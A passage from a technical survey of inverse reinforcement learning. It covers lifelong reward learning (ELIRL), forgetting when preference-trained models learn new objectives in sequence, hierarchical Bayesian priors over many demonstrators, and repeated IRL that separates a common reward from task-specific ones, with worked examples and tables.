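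The curves also mix two effects, a better start on new tasks and later improvement on old ones, and a falling curve alone cannot separate them. With 10 training tasks, 90 of the 100 evaluated tasks are new to L, so the average mostly reflects forward transfer. With 100, L has been trained on every task, so the average reflects the total effect of sharing.

Their timing results are exact. The table gives the average number of seconds needed to learn one task.

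| Method | Objectworld | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL | 16.6 | 18.3 |
| ELIRL | 17.1 | 21.4 |
| ELIRL with refreshed coefficients | 17.1 | 21.4 |
| Gaussian-process IRL | 1,008.2 | 392.1 |

Sharing reward components added about 3% to the base learner's time in Objectworld and 17% in Highway. Updating the coefficients took about a hundredth of a second. Learning all 100 Objectworld tasks would take ELIRL 28 minutes, compared with 28 hours for Gaussian-process IRL.

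The extra time was larger in Highway, which has a third as many features as Objectworld. The k²d³ term in ELIRL's running time therefore probably did not dominate at these sizes, although it would with thousands of features.

### What later tasks did to earlier ones

To measure backward transfer, Mendez and colleagues recorded the reward difference for each task when ELIRL first learned it and again after it had learned all 100 tasks. They plotted the change against the task's position in the sequence, averaged over the 20 orders. The learned rewards for earlier tasks generally improved, although ELIRL received no new demonstrations of those tasks. Rewards for some of the earliest tasks got worse when their coefficients stayed frozen. Refreshing the coefficients reduced those losses and made the gains larger.

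The earliest tasks have the most to gain because ELIRL learned them with a poor basis. They are also the most at risk, since L changes most after their coefficients are set. ELIRL's initialization probably adds to the problem, because each of the first k tasks starts with its own single-task estimate as a column of L and with coefficients close to (1, 0, …, 0).

Suppose Cora comes first and her weights (−4, 2, −1) fill the first column. Later drivers gradually turn that column into the shared component (−2, 1, 0). Cora's frozen coefficients still select only the first column, so ELIRL now gives her a lane weight of zero. Refreshing changes her coefficients to about (2, −1) and restores her dislike of the left lane.

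Positive backward transfer does not prove that sharing helped an early task overall. If a bad initial basis raised a task's error from 0.30 to 0.45 and later tasks reduced it to 0.35, backward transfer would be +0.10, but the error would still be 0.05 higher than without sharing. The published comparison averages over all tasks, so it does not show how the earliest ones compared with their own single-task fits. Mendez and colleagues also plotted backward transfer only for the reward difference, so the size of the change in the old tasks' behaviour is unknown.

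### Different feature spaces and continuous positions

To test the extension to tasks with different features, Mendez and colleagues built 40 versions of Objectworld by combining 20 grid sizes, from 5 to 24, with either three or five outer colours. Each version had 10 tasks, with 16 demonstrations per task. Over 10 random orders, a learner that shared a basis across all the versions recovered rewards more accurately than one that shared only within a version. Refreshing mattered more here because a task from a new version can change the shared components a lot. They reported only the reward difference for this test.

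The experiment with continuous positions used 50 navigation tasks on a plane, with randomly placed objects whose rewards decrease with distance. It compared ELIRL with its base learner, the Levine and Koltun method. Over 20 task orders, ELIRL reached a lower value difference once it had seen enough tasks. This is a weaker test than the main one because it has half as many tasks and only one competing method.

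### Limits of the simulations

All the demonstrators were programs that acted optimally for a reward the researchers had written. A reviewer of Mendez and colleagues' paper asked for tests with human demonstrations, but the published experiments contain none. The results therefore do not show how much a wrong model of human behaviour would distort the shared basis.

The same reviewer doubted that ordinary users would supply 32 or 256 demonstrations of each task for dozens of tasks. The paper was motivated by reducing that burden, but its main experiments hold the number of demonstrations fixed and measure accuracy. They show that sharing makes better use of a given amount of data, but not how many fewer demonstrations a user could provide. BASIS, a later method that learns reward features in advance, has been tested for that reduction. Anyone could run a similar test on ELIRL by varying the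 number of trajectories in the public code, Lifelong-ML's *ELIRL* (2018).

More importantly, the researchers built the tasks to share structure, chose k to match, and gave the learner features that suit the true rewards. No driver in the simulation wants something that the others don't. The experiments therefore measure the benefit of sharing when its central assumption holds, but not the harm to a driver whose preferences fall outside the basis.

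The main comparison also lacks another method that shares rewards across tasks. Mendez and colleagues explain that existing methods were too slow for more than a few tasks or assumed that all tasks have the same states. They did compare ELIRL with one of these methods on a simplified Objectworld. A second reviewer raised the alternative of imitating each demonstrator directly and sharing components of the policies instead of the rewards. Without that baseline, the results favour sharing over not sharing but don't establish that rewards are the best thing to share.

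### Forgetting in models trained on preferences

Few IRL studies have repeated these measurements. FLAIR, which separates a common reward from personal ones, learned from a sequence of 100 demonstrations, but no IRL study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have tracked old and new tasks as Mendez and colleagues did. The closest recent evidence comes from models trained on *preferences*, in which a person or program picks the better of two responses or two clips of behaviour.

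The most complete measurements are by Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one objective and then another with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using four pairs of objectives and training each pair in both orders. DPO makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones, and the change in their relative probability serves as an implicit reward in place of a separate reward model.

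Their accuracy measure is the share of test pairs on which training widened the gap in favour of the preferred response, compared with the original model. A model that has learned nothing scores 50%. Each objective is trained first in one order and second in the other, so their results also give forward transfer, which is an objective's accuracy when trained second minus its accuracy when trained first. The table shows both transfers in percentage points.

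| Dataset | Order of training | Backward transfer to the earlier objective | Forward transfer to the later objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | harmless, then helpful | −5.6 | −8.3 |
| HH-RLHF | helpful, then harmless | −10.7 | −7.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | verbosity, then coherence | −6.0 | −6.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | coherence, then verbosity | −9.0 | −2.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmless, then helpful | +0.3 | −8.6 |
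| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpful, then harmless | −9.9 | −0.2 |
| UltraFeedback | instruction-following, then honesty | +2.7 | +3.6 |
| UltraFeedback | honesty, then instruction-following | +1.7 | +2.8 |

Only the UltraFeedback objectives, which overlap heavily, helped each other in both directions. Training on instruction-following alone raised accuracy on honesty to 84.3%, about as high as training on honesty itself did. In HH-RLHF, training on helpfulness alone lowered accuracy on harmlessness to 41.1%. The UltraFeedback accuracy gains are small for a test set of about 700 pairs, but the model's preference for the better response also grew on 78% to 81% of those pairs, so the improvement is probably real.

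Accuracy and average reward can move in opposite directions. When harmlessness was learned after helpfulness in PKU-SafeRLHF, the average implicit reward for helpfulness rose from 0.62 to 1.23, while accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. An average can rise because of large gains on some pairs even as many others get worse. The same could happen across people, so the average backward transfer over 100 drivers would not reveal a few whose results got much worse.

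Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether the two objectives pull the weights in opposite directions by comparing their gradients during the second stage. The gradients were almost perpendicular in all eight runs. They take this as suggestive evidence against direct conflict and consider drift or a difference in signal strength more likely. However, the gradients were just as close to perpendicular in UltraFeedback, where the objectives helped each other, so the measure does not distinguish pairs of objectives that help each other from pairs that harm each other.

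These losses probably overstate the risk for ELIRL. The language model uses one set of weights for both objectives, so changing them for one affects the other. ELIRL gives each task its own coefficients, so Ana's liking for the left lane can coexist with Cora's dislike of it. The DPO results are a better guide to what happens when a single reward has to fit new preferences.

### Protecting what the model learned earlier

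Methods that limit forgetting either restrict how the shared weights change or freeze them. *COPR* (2024) and *LifeAlign* (2025) constrain a language model's training so that it forgets less of the old preferences as it learns new ones, and both report better results than existing continual-learning methods.

In *HPSv3++* (2026), the protected model is a reward model that scores generated images. The researchers extended it to images from a newer generator. At each step they calculated one gradient from the new comparisons and another from the old ones, and if the two conflicted they removed the conflicting part of the new gradient:

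g = g_new − (g_new · g_old / ‖g_old‖²) g_old

If the old gradient is (1, 0) and the new one is (−1, 2), the update follows (0, 2), which leaves the old objective unchanged to a first approximation. Accuracy on the old benchmark was about 77.5% after this stage, close to the original model's 77%. It later reached 86.7%, but this is weak evidence of backward transfer because the researchers had also switched to a newer underlying vision-language model and added a second training stage with extra inputs. The method also needs old data at every step, whereas ELIRL needs only a stored summary of each task.

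*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes reward models for a chat product that its developers retrained as new batches of preferences arrived. Scores on earlier batches stayed stable or rose slightly. The developers describe adding new data at each round, so the old batches may have stayed in the training set, which would explain the stable scores. Earlier data alone predicted later preferences poorly. Before training on a new batch, the models predicted its preferences with only about 55–60% accuracy for pre-written chats and 50–55% for interactive ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

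In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) studied robots that already had a working reward model and then had to learn a user's preferred style from 20 to 400 comparisons. In one simulated task, a robot arm closes a drawer, and the new user wants it to push from the right. After ordinary fine-tuning on 200 comparisons, the reward model gave high rewards only in a narrow range of situations, and the arm could learn to avoid the left side without closing the drawer. The researchers call this *catastrophic reward forgetting*.

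Their remedy freezes the original reward model and adds a small trainable correction to each layer's weights, a product of two thin matrices. Because the correction has low rank, training on a few hundred comparisons can distort fewer parameters. On a button-pressing task with 200 comparisons, the adapted robots earned an average return of 1,044 on the original task, against 210 after fine-tuning. With 400 comparisons, the returns were 1,825 and 1,290, so fine-tuning did less damage with more data.

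In another test, a four-legged robot had to follow a person while staying on one side. It completed the original task in 65% of 20 trials with the low-rank correction and in 10% after fine-tuning. With a competing method that creates extra training comparisons, the robot completed the task in 75% of trials but came close to hitting the person in 40%, compared with 10% for the correction.

Programs generated the comparisons in these experiments, and each robot adapted only once. The table of simulated returns also doesn't include returns from before adaptation, so it ranks the methods but doesn't measure backward transfer as defined above. The ranking still supports keeping a shared reward separate from a personal addition when the new user has supplied little data.

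A learner can also avoid forgetting by never updating the shared part. *LoRe* (2025), a method for personalising language models, keeps the reward basis fixed when a new user arrives and estimates only that user's weights on it. Backward transfer is therefore exactly zero, so data from later users cannot make an earlier user's reward worse or correct a mistake in the basis.

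## Hierarchical Bayesian priors over many demonstrators

A hierarchical prior makes unusual rewards improbable but still possible, whereas a fixed reward basis rules out some drivers' preferences. Researchers learn such a prior from a group of demonstrators by extending Bayesian IRL, which infers a probability distribution over one demonstrator's reward.

### Bayesian IRL for one demonstrator

Maximum entropy IRL returns a single best set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical record of behaviour contains too little information for a single answer, and calculated a probability for every candidate reward instead. The calculation starts from a *prior*, a distribution over rewards that describes what is plausible before any observation. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed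 actions under each reward:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

The result is the *posterior* distribution. For the likelihood, Bayesian IRL usually assumes that the demonstrator chooses better actions more often:

P(a | s, R) = exp(c Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c Q*(s, b))

In this rule, called *softmax*, Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The parameter c measures the demonstrator's consistency. At c = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as c grows the best action becomes nearly certain.

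Ramachandran and Amir's posterior formula treats the denominator as a constant, although it changes with the reward. Taken literally, with a uniform prior, the formula would make the highest allowed reward in every state the most probable explanation of any behaviour. Later versions keep the full denominator.

The prior matters because behaviour leaves the reward ambiguous. Suppose a new driver shares Ana's weights, (−2, 1, 1), and chooses many times among her three manoeuvres. The lookalike weights (0, −1, 2) predict the same choices, so only the prior can distinguish them. A normal prior centred on zero, with equal variance for every weight, slightly favours the lookalike, whose squared weights add up to 5 rather than 6. A prior centred on (−4, 2, 0), the mean of the three example drivers, with a variance of 4 for each weight, instead makes Ana's weights about 18 times as probable as the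 lookalike's.

Ramachandran and Amir chose their priors by hand. They suggested a uniform prior when nothing is known, a normal or Laplace prior when most states probably have negligible rewards, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends when a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. They also proved that Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm gives the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, provided the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known.

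A user who needs one reward must pick it from the posterior. The posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error, and Ramachandran and Amir proved that the optimal policy for the mean reward also has the smallest expected loss. Choi and Kim (2015), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this policy can nevertheless contradict the demonstrated behaviour. In a row of five states where the demonstrator always acted optimally, it chose a different action from the demonstrator in one state, even though they had centred the prior on the true reward. The optimal policy for the most probable reward matched the demonstrator's.

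Computing the posterior is slow. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, moves through a grid of reward vectors and needs the optimal policy at each point it evaluates. It saves time by keeping the current policy and updating it only when a new reward makes it suboptimal. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) sample values instead of rewards, because calculating a reward from values takes much less computation than calculating values from a reward.

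### Learning the prior from a group

With many demonstrators, the centre and spread of the prior no longer need to be guesses. A hierarchical model adds a level above the individual rewards:

(μ, Σ) ~ hyperprior

θᵢ ~ Normal(μ, Σ), for each driver i

actions of driver i ~ P(actions | θᵢ)

The group mean μ is a typical driver's weights, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how drivers vary around it. The *hyperprior* is a prior over μ and Σ, and it is usually vague. Ben's recordings inform the estimate of his weights, which shifts the estimates of μ and Σ and so changes the prior for Ana.

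The spread Σ determines how much each driver's data influence the reward estimates for the others. If Σ is zero, every driver has the same reward. This is *complete pooling*, which Ziebart and colleagues assumed for their 25 taxi drivers. If Σ is enormous, the group has no influence on any individual's estimate. This is *no pooling*, as in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which infers a separate reward for each recorded driver. *Partial pooling* lies between these extremes, at a point that depends on the data.

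### The shrinkage formula

The case of a single weight shows how partial pooling works. Let θ be one driver's weight on speed. Across the group, θ has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The researcher has n noisy measurements y₁, …, yₙ of this driver's θ, each with normal noise of variance σ². Up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

−(θ − μ)²/(2τ²) − Σⱼ (yⱼ − θ)²/(2σ²)

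The first term penalises distance from the group mean and the second penalises distance from the driver's own measurements. The posterior peaks where the derivative is zero:

(μ − θ)/τ² + n(ȳ − θ)/σ² = 0

where ȳ is the average of the driver's measurements. Solving for θ gives

θ̂ = w ȳ + (1 − w) μ, with w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

The estimate is a weighted average of the driver's own average and the group mean. The weight on the driver's own average, w, grows with the number of measurements and with the real differences between drivers, and falls with the noise.

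Suppose the group mean is 1, the variance between people is 0.25, the noise variance is 1, and a driver's four observations average 2. Then w = (4 × 0.25)/(4 × 0.25 + 1) = 0.5, and the estimate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The estimate is halfway between the driver's average and the group mean because the four observations carry as much information as the group does.

The table shows how the estimate changes as observations accumulate if the driver's average stays at 2. The last three columns give each approach's expected squared error, averaged over drivers from this group.

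| Observations | w | Partial-pooling estimate | Error, no pooling | Error, complete pooling | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Partial pooling has the lowest average error in every row, but its error for an atypical driver can be higher than that of a separate fit.

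*reBandit* (2024), an algorithm for helping people reduce their cannabis use, applies the same normal model to several weights per person. It observes a numerical outcome after each decision, whereas IRL observes only choices, so in IRL the formula is an approximation. Using the summary that ELIRL keeps for each task, the single-task estimate αᵢ and the curvature matrix Hᵢ, it becomes

θ̂ᵢ = (nᵢHᵢ + Σ⁻¹)⁻¹ (nᵢHᵢαᵢ + Σ⁻¹μ)

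where nᵢ is the driver's number of trajectories. Unlike ELIRL's penalty, the pull towards the group mean weakens as a driver's data accumulate, but only in the directions that the driver's choices reveal.

Ana's three manoeuvres give no information about the weights along the direction (2, −2, 1). If the prior is centred on (−4, 2, 0) and gives every weight the same independent spread, then even with unlimited recordings of these manoeuvres, the estimated weights for a driver whose true weights are (−2, 1, 1) are (−3.56, 2.56, 0.22). They predict the driver's choices among the three manoeuvres perfectly, but they nearly remove the driver's liking for the left lane.

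A full covariance matrix can fix this. In the three-driver example, the closeness weight is always −2 times the speed weight. If Σ captures that pattern, the only weights that fit both the group and Ana's choices are her true ones. However, for the highway simulation's 71 features, the matrix has 2,556 separate entries, and estimating them takes many drivers. A shared basis with normally distributed coefficients has fewer parameters to estimate because its covariance matrix has low rank.

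### Full hierarchical inference and empirical Bayes

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) distinguishes two common ways to find the group distribution. *Empirical Bayes* picks one group distribution, for example the one that makes everyone's data most probable, and treats it as known. Full hierarchical inference, which the paper uses, keeps a posterior over group distributions and averages over it.

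Empirical Bayes and full inference differ most in small groups. Suppose three drivers supply four observations each, with noise variance 1, and their averages are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Noise alone would give such averages a variance of 0.25, and these three vary no more than that. The maximum likelihood estimate of τ² is therefore zero, and empirical Bayes gives all three drivers a weight of 1. The data hardly justify treating τ² as exactly zero, because a τ² of 0.25 would make the same averages 58% as probable, and it would raise the third driver's estimate to 1.25. Full inference weighs all the plausible values of τ² and gives that driver an estimate somewhat above 1. With hundreds of drivers the two approaches nearly agree, and empirical Bayes usually takes less computation.

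*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a study of people working with a recommender robot, used a method close to empirical Bayes. The robot learned one number for each person, the weight they put on health as opposed to time. The researchers first ran Bayesian IRL on earlier participants' data, starting from a uniform prior, and built an "average" distribution from the results. They used this distribution as the prior in one experiment. In another, they used a uniform prior to imitate a setting with no earlier data.

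Averaging the earlier participants' posteriors gives a prior that is too wide, because it includes each participant's uncertainty as well as the real differences between people. In the example with group variance 0.25 and four observations per person, this prior would have a variance of 0.75, and the new driver's estimate would be 1.75 instead of 1.5. The error is cautious, since it keeps each person's estimate closer to their own data.

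A normal prior is a poor choice if people fall into distinct types. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) instead uses a Dirichlet process mixture, which groups behaviour into clusters with one reward each and infers the number of clusters from the data.

### Joint priors over rewards and policies

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's framework covers one expert performing several tasks and several experts performing the same task with different preferences. Each demonstration m has its own reward ρₘ and policy πₘ. A joint prior links the reward and policy because a demonstrator's policy depends on what they want. The hyperprior is a distribution over these joint priors. The paper proposes two ways to construct the joint prior.

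Under their multitask reward-policy prior, each demonstrator has a reward drawn from the group's reward distribution and follows a softmax policy for it. The consistency c varies between demonstrators and has a Gamma distribution, so it is positive. The rewards come from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are non-negative and add up to 1 across the states. This fixes the reward's scale, so a driver like Ben, whose choices look like a stronger version of someone else's, gets a larger c instead of a larger reward.

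The simplest way to estimate the model is by Monte Carlo sampling, repeated K times:

1. Draw a group distribution from the hyperprior.
2. Draw a reward and a value of c for every task from that group distribution.
3. Solve each task's decision problem and calculate the probability of its recorded actions under the resulting softmax policy.
4. Multiply these probabilities over all tasks to get the weight of the whole draw.

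The estimated reward of a task is the weighted average of its K drawn rewards. The method is simple but wasteful, because each draw must fit every task at once. If one random reward in ten fits a given driver reasonably well, only one draw in 10²⁰ fits 20 drivers. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf therefore also used Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which keeps a current guess and changes it gradually.

Their other model, the policy optimality prior, drops the softmax rule, which they considered awkward and hard to justify. The researcher instead specifies how close to optimal the demonstrator probably is. A policy is ε-optimal for a reward if its value is less than ε below the best policy's value from every starting state. The method samples plausible policies from the recorded actions, calculates each policy's loss under every candidate reward, and distributes probability among the rewards for which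 that loss is small enough.

Suppose one sampled policy loses 0, 0.5 and 2 under three equally weighted candidate rewards, A, B and C. The prior on ε is exponential with parameter 1. With probability 0.39, ε is below 0.5 and only A qualifies. With probability 0.47, ε is between 0.5 and 2, and this probability is split equally between A and B. With probability 0.14, ε is above 2, and this probability is split equally among all three. The totals are 0.67 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.05 for C.

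A weakness of this construction is that a reward equal in every state always qualifies. Every policy is optimal for such a reward, so no behaviour can count against it, whereas under the softmax rule some behaviour would.

For the policy optimality prior, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proved a bound on the sampling error. With K sampled policies, a finite set of candidate rewards and rewards between 0 and 1, the expected error in the estimated values is at most

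(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K)

With γ = 0.95, values can be as high as 20. The bound is about 0.70 for 10,000 samples and 0.08 for a million. It limits only the distance between the estimate and the exact posterior, so more samples cannot make up for too few demonstrations or a badly chosen prior. It also does not apply directly when the set of possible rewards is infinite.

### What their experiments found

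Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested both models on simulated demonstrators. One set of experiments used the chain task, a small decision problem with its states in a row. They drew the rewards from a Dirichlet distribution and divided 10 demonstrations among 1, 2, 5 or 10 tasks. The reward-policy model's advantage over directly imitating the demonstrator grew with the number of tasks. With 10 tasks, there is only one demonstration of each, so information from the other tasks should be most valuable.

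They also varied the length of the demonstration for a single task, a five-state chain. The optimality model consistently outperformed the imitator, while the Monte Carlo version of the reward-policy model converged slowly. With a lot of data, few rewards drawn from the prior fit it, whereas the optimality model samples policies that already reflect the data.

A harder test used randomly generated decision problems. The researchers drew the parameters of the group's Dirichlet distribution from Gamma distributions, then drew each task's reward from that Dirichlet. Each demonstrator followed a softmax policy, with c between 2 and 8, for one 50-step recording. The results are averages over 100 runs. With 20 tasks, a flat model that assumes a single reward for all demonstrations produced better policies than the demonstrators' own, and the hierarchical model clearly improved on the flat one.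 As the number of tasks grew, the hierarchical model improved further and the flat model slowly got worse.

The flat model pools completely, so this result is good evidence that partial pooling beats complete pooling when rewards differ. It is weaker evidence against fitting each task separately, because the paper describes single-task methods as ignoring the differences among tasks. The simulated rewards also came from the same family of distributions that the hierarchical model assumes. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proposed using the method to study the motivations of people and animals in behavioural experiments, but all their demonstrators were programs.

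### One baseline reward for many tasks

The group can also consist of one person's tasks. In *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, Li and Burdick (2017) assume that a demonstrator has an inherent reward for each state, reflecting for example the effort of holding a pose or crossing a patch of ground, and changes it as little as possible to suit each task. For instance, someone who walks to the shop and later to the station has a different goal each time but the same dislike of hills.

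They write the baseline reward as r_b and task i's reward as rᵢ, and choose all of them together:

minimise Σᵢ [ Lᵢ(ζᵢ, rᵢ) + D(rᵢ, r_b) ]

Lᵢ measures how badly rᵢ explains the demonstrations ζᵢ of task i, and D measures the difference between rᵢ and the baseline. In probabilistic terms, each task's reward comes from a distribution centred on r_b, with probability proportional to exp(−D). (The published formula lacks the minus sign, which would make large changes more probable than small ones.)

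The method is simpler than full hierarchical inference. It finds one best baseline and one best reward per task without measuring uncertainty, and the strength of the pull depends on the chosen D instead of an estimated spread. It is also fast because Li and Burdick train a neural network to represent the sum of a state's reward and its discounted future value. They can then calculate the reward directly from the network without solving the decision problem at every step.

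The choice of D matters because tasks usually differ by a lot in a few states, mainly at the goal. Suppose one task in ten has a reward of 10 at some location and the other nine have 0 there. If D were the squared difference, the best baseline at that location would be the average, 1, which would wrongly make the location attractive in every task. Li and Burdick use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for differences up to 1 and linear beyond that. With this loss, the best baseline is about 0.11, so one unusual task hardly affects the others.

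The experiments used simulated terrain with several hills, with 10 random worlds, 1 to 16 tasks with different destinations, and 1 to 10 trajectories per task. Accuracy was the correlation between the learned and true rewards. Sharing improved accuracy significantly, and Huber loss did best on average. The L2 distance and the standard deviation of the differences did about equally well, but a penalty based on information entropy did very badly. A model of this kind can therefore fail because of its distance measure even when the tasks share a baseline.

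Li and Burdick also applied the method to patients with spinal cord injuries, who sat on a force sensor and leaned in the directions a physician called out. The model had 80,000 states, combining position on a 100-by-100 grid with eight directions of movement. Across six experiments, with and without electrical stimulation, the correlation between the learned reward and the ideal reward for following the instruction ranged from −0.39 to 0.50. Li and Burdick attribute the differences to how well the patients could move in each direction, but a low correlation could equally mean that the model failed to recover what the patient was trying to do. They did not fit these data without the shared baseline, so the patient results don't show whether it helped.

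### Applications to real people and animals

Limited searches of arXiv and PubMed found no IRL study that measures how much a group distribution over people or animals improves held-out prediction, though one may exist. IRL researchers also use "hierarchical" for several other things, which makes such a study harder to find. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) uses it for people who plan in large steps made of smaller ones. Its model predicted the goals of people playing Wikispeedia, a game of navigating between Wikipedia articles, much more accurately than ordinary Bayesian IRL, but the gain came from modelling planning. In a review of recent work, *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) uses "hierarchical" for models in which one agent switches between several hidden intentions.

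Choi and Kim's 2015 model seems closest, since it has a hyperprior over rewards and they tested it on real drivers. In fourfold cross-validation on 1,861 trips by 20 San Francisco taxis, covering 4,335 miles, it predicted turns and routes more accurately than ordinary Bayesian IRL and maximum entropy IRL. However, all 20 taxis share one weight vector. The extra level learns how consistent the drivers are and how large the weights tend to be, so the improvement doesn't show whether a separate reward for each driver would help.

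Other studies compare people or animals without a group prior. In *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), participants pumped up a virtual balloon and decided when to stop. The researchers fitted one model to everyone and separate models to risk-prone and risk-averse participants. The average test log-likelihoods (higher is better) were −1.36 for everyone, −0.89 for the risk-prone group and −1.40 for the risk-averse group. The researchers conclude that risk-prone people are easier to predict. These figures do not show that splitting the group helped, because each model was tested on different data. A fair test would score the model fitted to everyone on the risk-prone participants alone.

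*MA-UITD* (2026) fits a separate reward to each mouse in pairs that had to reach the same place to earn a reward. Mice that followed their partner valued closeness strongly, and leaders valued it much less. The paper averages the fitted reward curves across pairs only after fitting, so the average doesn't affect any mouse's estimate. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that reward weights fitted to one person's ten reaching trials predicted a second person's movements well. This preliminary test suggests that people may share much of the reward behind simple movements, in which case a group prior would be narrow and useful.

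Group priors are more common in behavioural research on how people and animals learn from known rewards. *Age-related differences in prefrontal glutamate are associated with increased working memory decay* sets up a learning model of 78 participants with and without a group level, a comparison that IRL studies could copy. *The Periaqueductal Gray Selectively Supports Reversal Learning During a Flexible Discrimination Task* cites earlier evidence that group priors improve predictive accuracy, but it also shows the risk of choosing the group badly. Six mice learned a rule, and six others learned the rule and then its reversal. The researchers fitted the two sets separately because a common prior would have made the mice that never faced a reversal look like faster learners than they were.

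A direct test in IRL would fit the same people with no pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling, then predict each person's held-out trajectories. It would also need to vary the amount of data per person. In the one-weight example, partial pooling has half the error of either alternative at four observations, but only 20% less error than the better alternative at one observation or at sixteen. A study with hundreds of trials per person could therefore find almost no benefit even if the group distribution is correct.

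## Separating a common reward from a personal one

When a reward is the sum of a part that stays fixed across the data and a part that changes, behaviour alone does not determine how to divide the reward between them. Researchers resolve this by assuming that the learner already knows the changing part, or by requiring the learner to keep that part as small as possible.

### One person, many known tasks

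Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner knows the changing part. They consider one person who performs many tasks, such as fetching coffee and driving to work. The person brings the same reward θ* to all of them, which covers general concerns such as health, money and the law, and each task adds a reward R of its own. The person maximises

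Y = θ* + R

The learner is given R and must find θ*. For a self-driving car, R might reward completing a parallel-parking manoeuvre, while θ* represents a good driver's courtesy in not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

Amin and colleagues assume that the person acts optimally, so a single demonstration shows which option is best but not by how much. Changing R helps reveal the amount. Suppose Ana values overtaking at 4 and following at 2. She still overtakes if a toll lowers the value of overtaking by 1.5, but she follows if the toll lowers it by 2.5. The learner can conclude that overtaking is worth between 1.5 and 2.5 more to her than following, and trying other tolls would narrow the range.

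Adding the same number to θ* in every state changes no choice, however much the tasks vary. Amin and colleagues prove that this constant is the only part of θ* that cannot be identified. If two candidate rewards differ by more than a constant, R can be set to minus the first. The total reward is then zero in every state under the first candidate, so every policy is optimal, but under the second some states are better than others, so some policies are suboptimal in a suitable environment. They remove the constant by fixing the reward of one reference state at zero.

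### When the learner chooses the tasks

If the learner can design the tasks, it can find the common reward θ* by binary search. In the environment Amin and colleagues use for the proof, the person starts in a random state s and either stays there for good or moves to a reference state with zero reward. If the person stays, θ*(s) + R(s) must be at least zero, where R is the task reward the learner chose. If the person leaves, the sum must be at most zero. Suppose the true θ*(s) is 0.3 and the learner knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. When the learner sets R(s) to 0, the person stays, which narrows the range to between 0 and 1. When it then sets R(s) to −0.5, the person leaves, which narrows the range to between 0 and 0.5.

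| Task | R(s) | The person | Remaining range for θ*(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | stays | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | leaves | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | leaves | 0.25 to 0.375 |

After four tasks, the midpoint of the range is within 0.0625 of the truth, and after seven it is within 0.01. Reaching an error of ε takes O(log(1/ε)) tasks. The number of states does not affect this count, because each task sets a separate R for every state and halves all the ranges at once. But a demonstration here means the person's behaviour from every possible starting state, so on a large map each task would require a lot of work from the person.

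The learner doesn't need to control R. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), which this work extends, changed only the environment and used no task reward. Controlling only R is less powerful, because in a fixed environment the learner can never measure θ* along a direction in which all the available policies score the same. For example, no toll or bonus on Ana's three manoeuvres would separate her true weights from the lookalike (0, −1, 2). If the policies vary in every direction, the learner can recover θ* by choosing task rewards, with an error that grows as the variation in the weakest direction shrinks.

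The learner usually has to choose from the environments available. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a learner that first cycles through all of them to get a reliable estimate, then asks for demonstrations in the ones that reduce its uncertainty. They prove that the error falls at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments, and in their experiments the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

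### When the tasks simply arrive

Amin and colleagues also study a learner that cannot choose its tasks. The learner proposes a policy for each new task. If that policy is more than ε worse than the person's best, it counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the right behaviour. The learner aims to make few mistakes.

It keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) of candidate rewards that is sure to contain θ*, and acts as if θ* were the centre c. Let x be the average feature totals of the policy it proposed and x* those of the person's policy. After a mistake, it knows two things:

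(θ* + R) · (x* − x) > ε

(c + R) · (x* − x) ≤ 0

The first inequality holds because the person's policy was better by more than ε, and the second because the learner had judged its own policy to be at least as good. Subtracting the second from the first gives

(θ* − c) · (x* − x) > ε

The task reward cancels, so the result constrains only θ*, which must lie on one particular side of a plane through c. The learner discards the other half of the ellipsoid and finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half.

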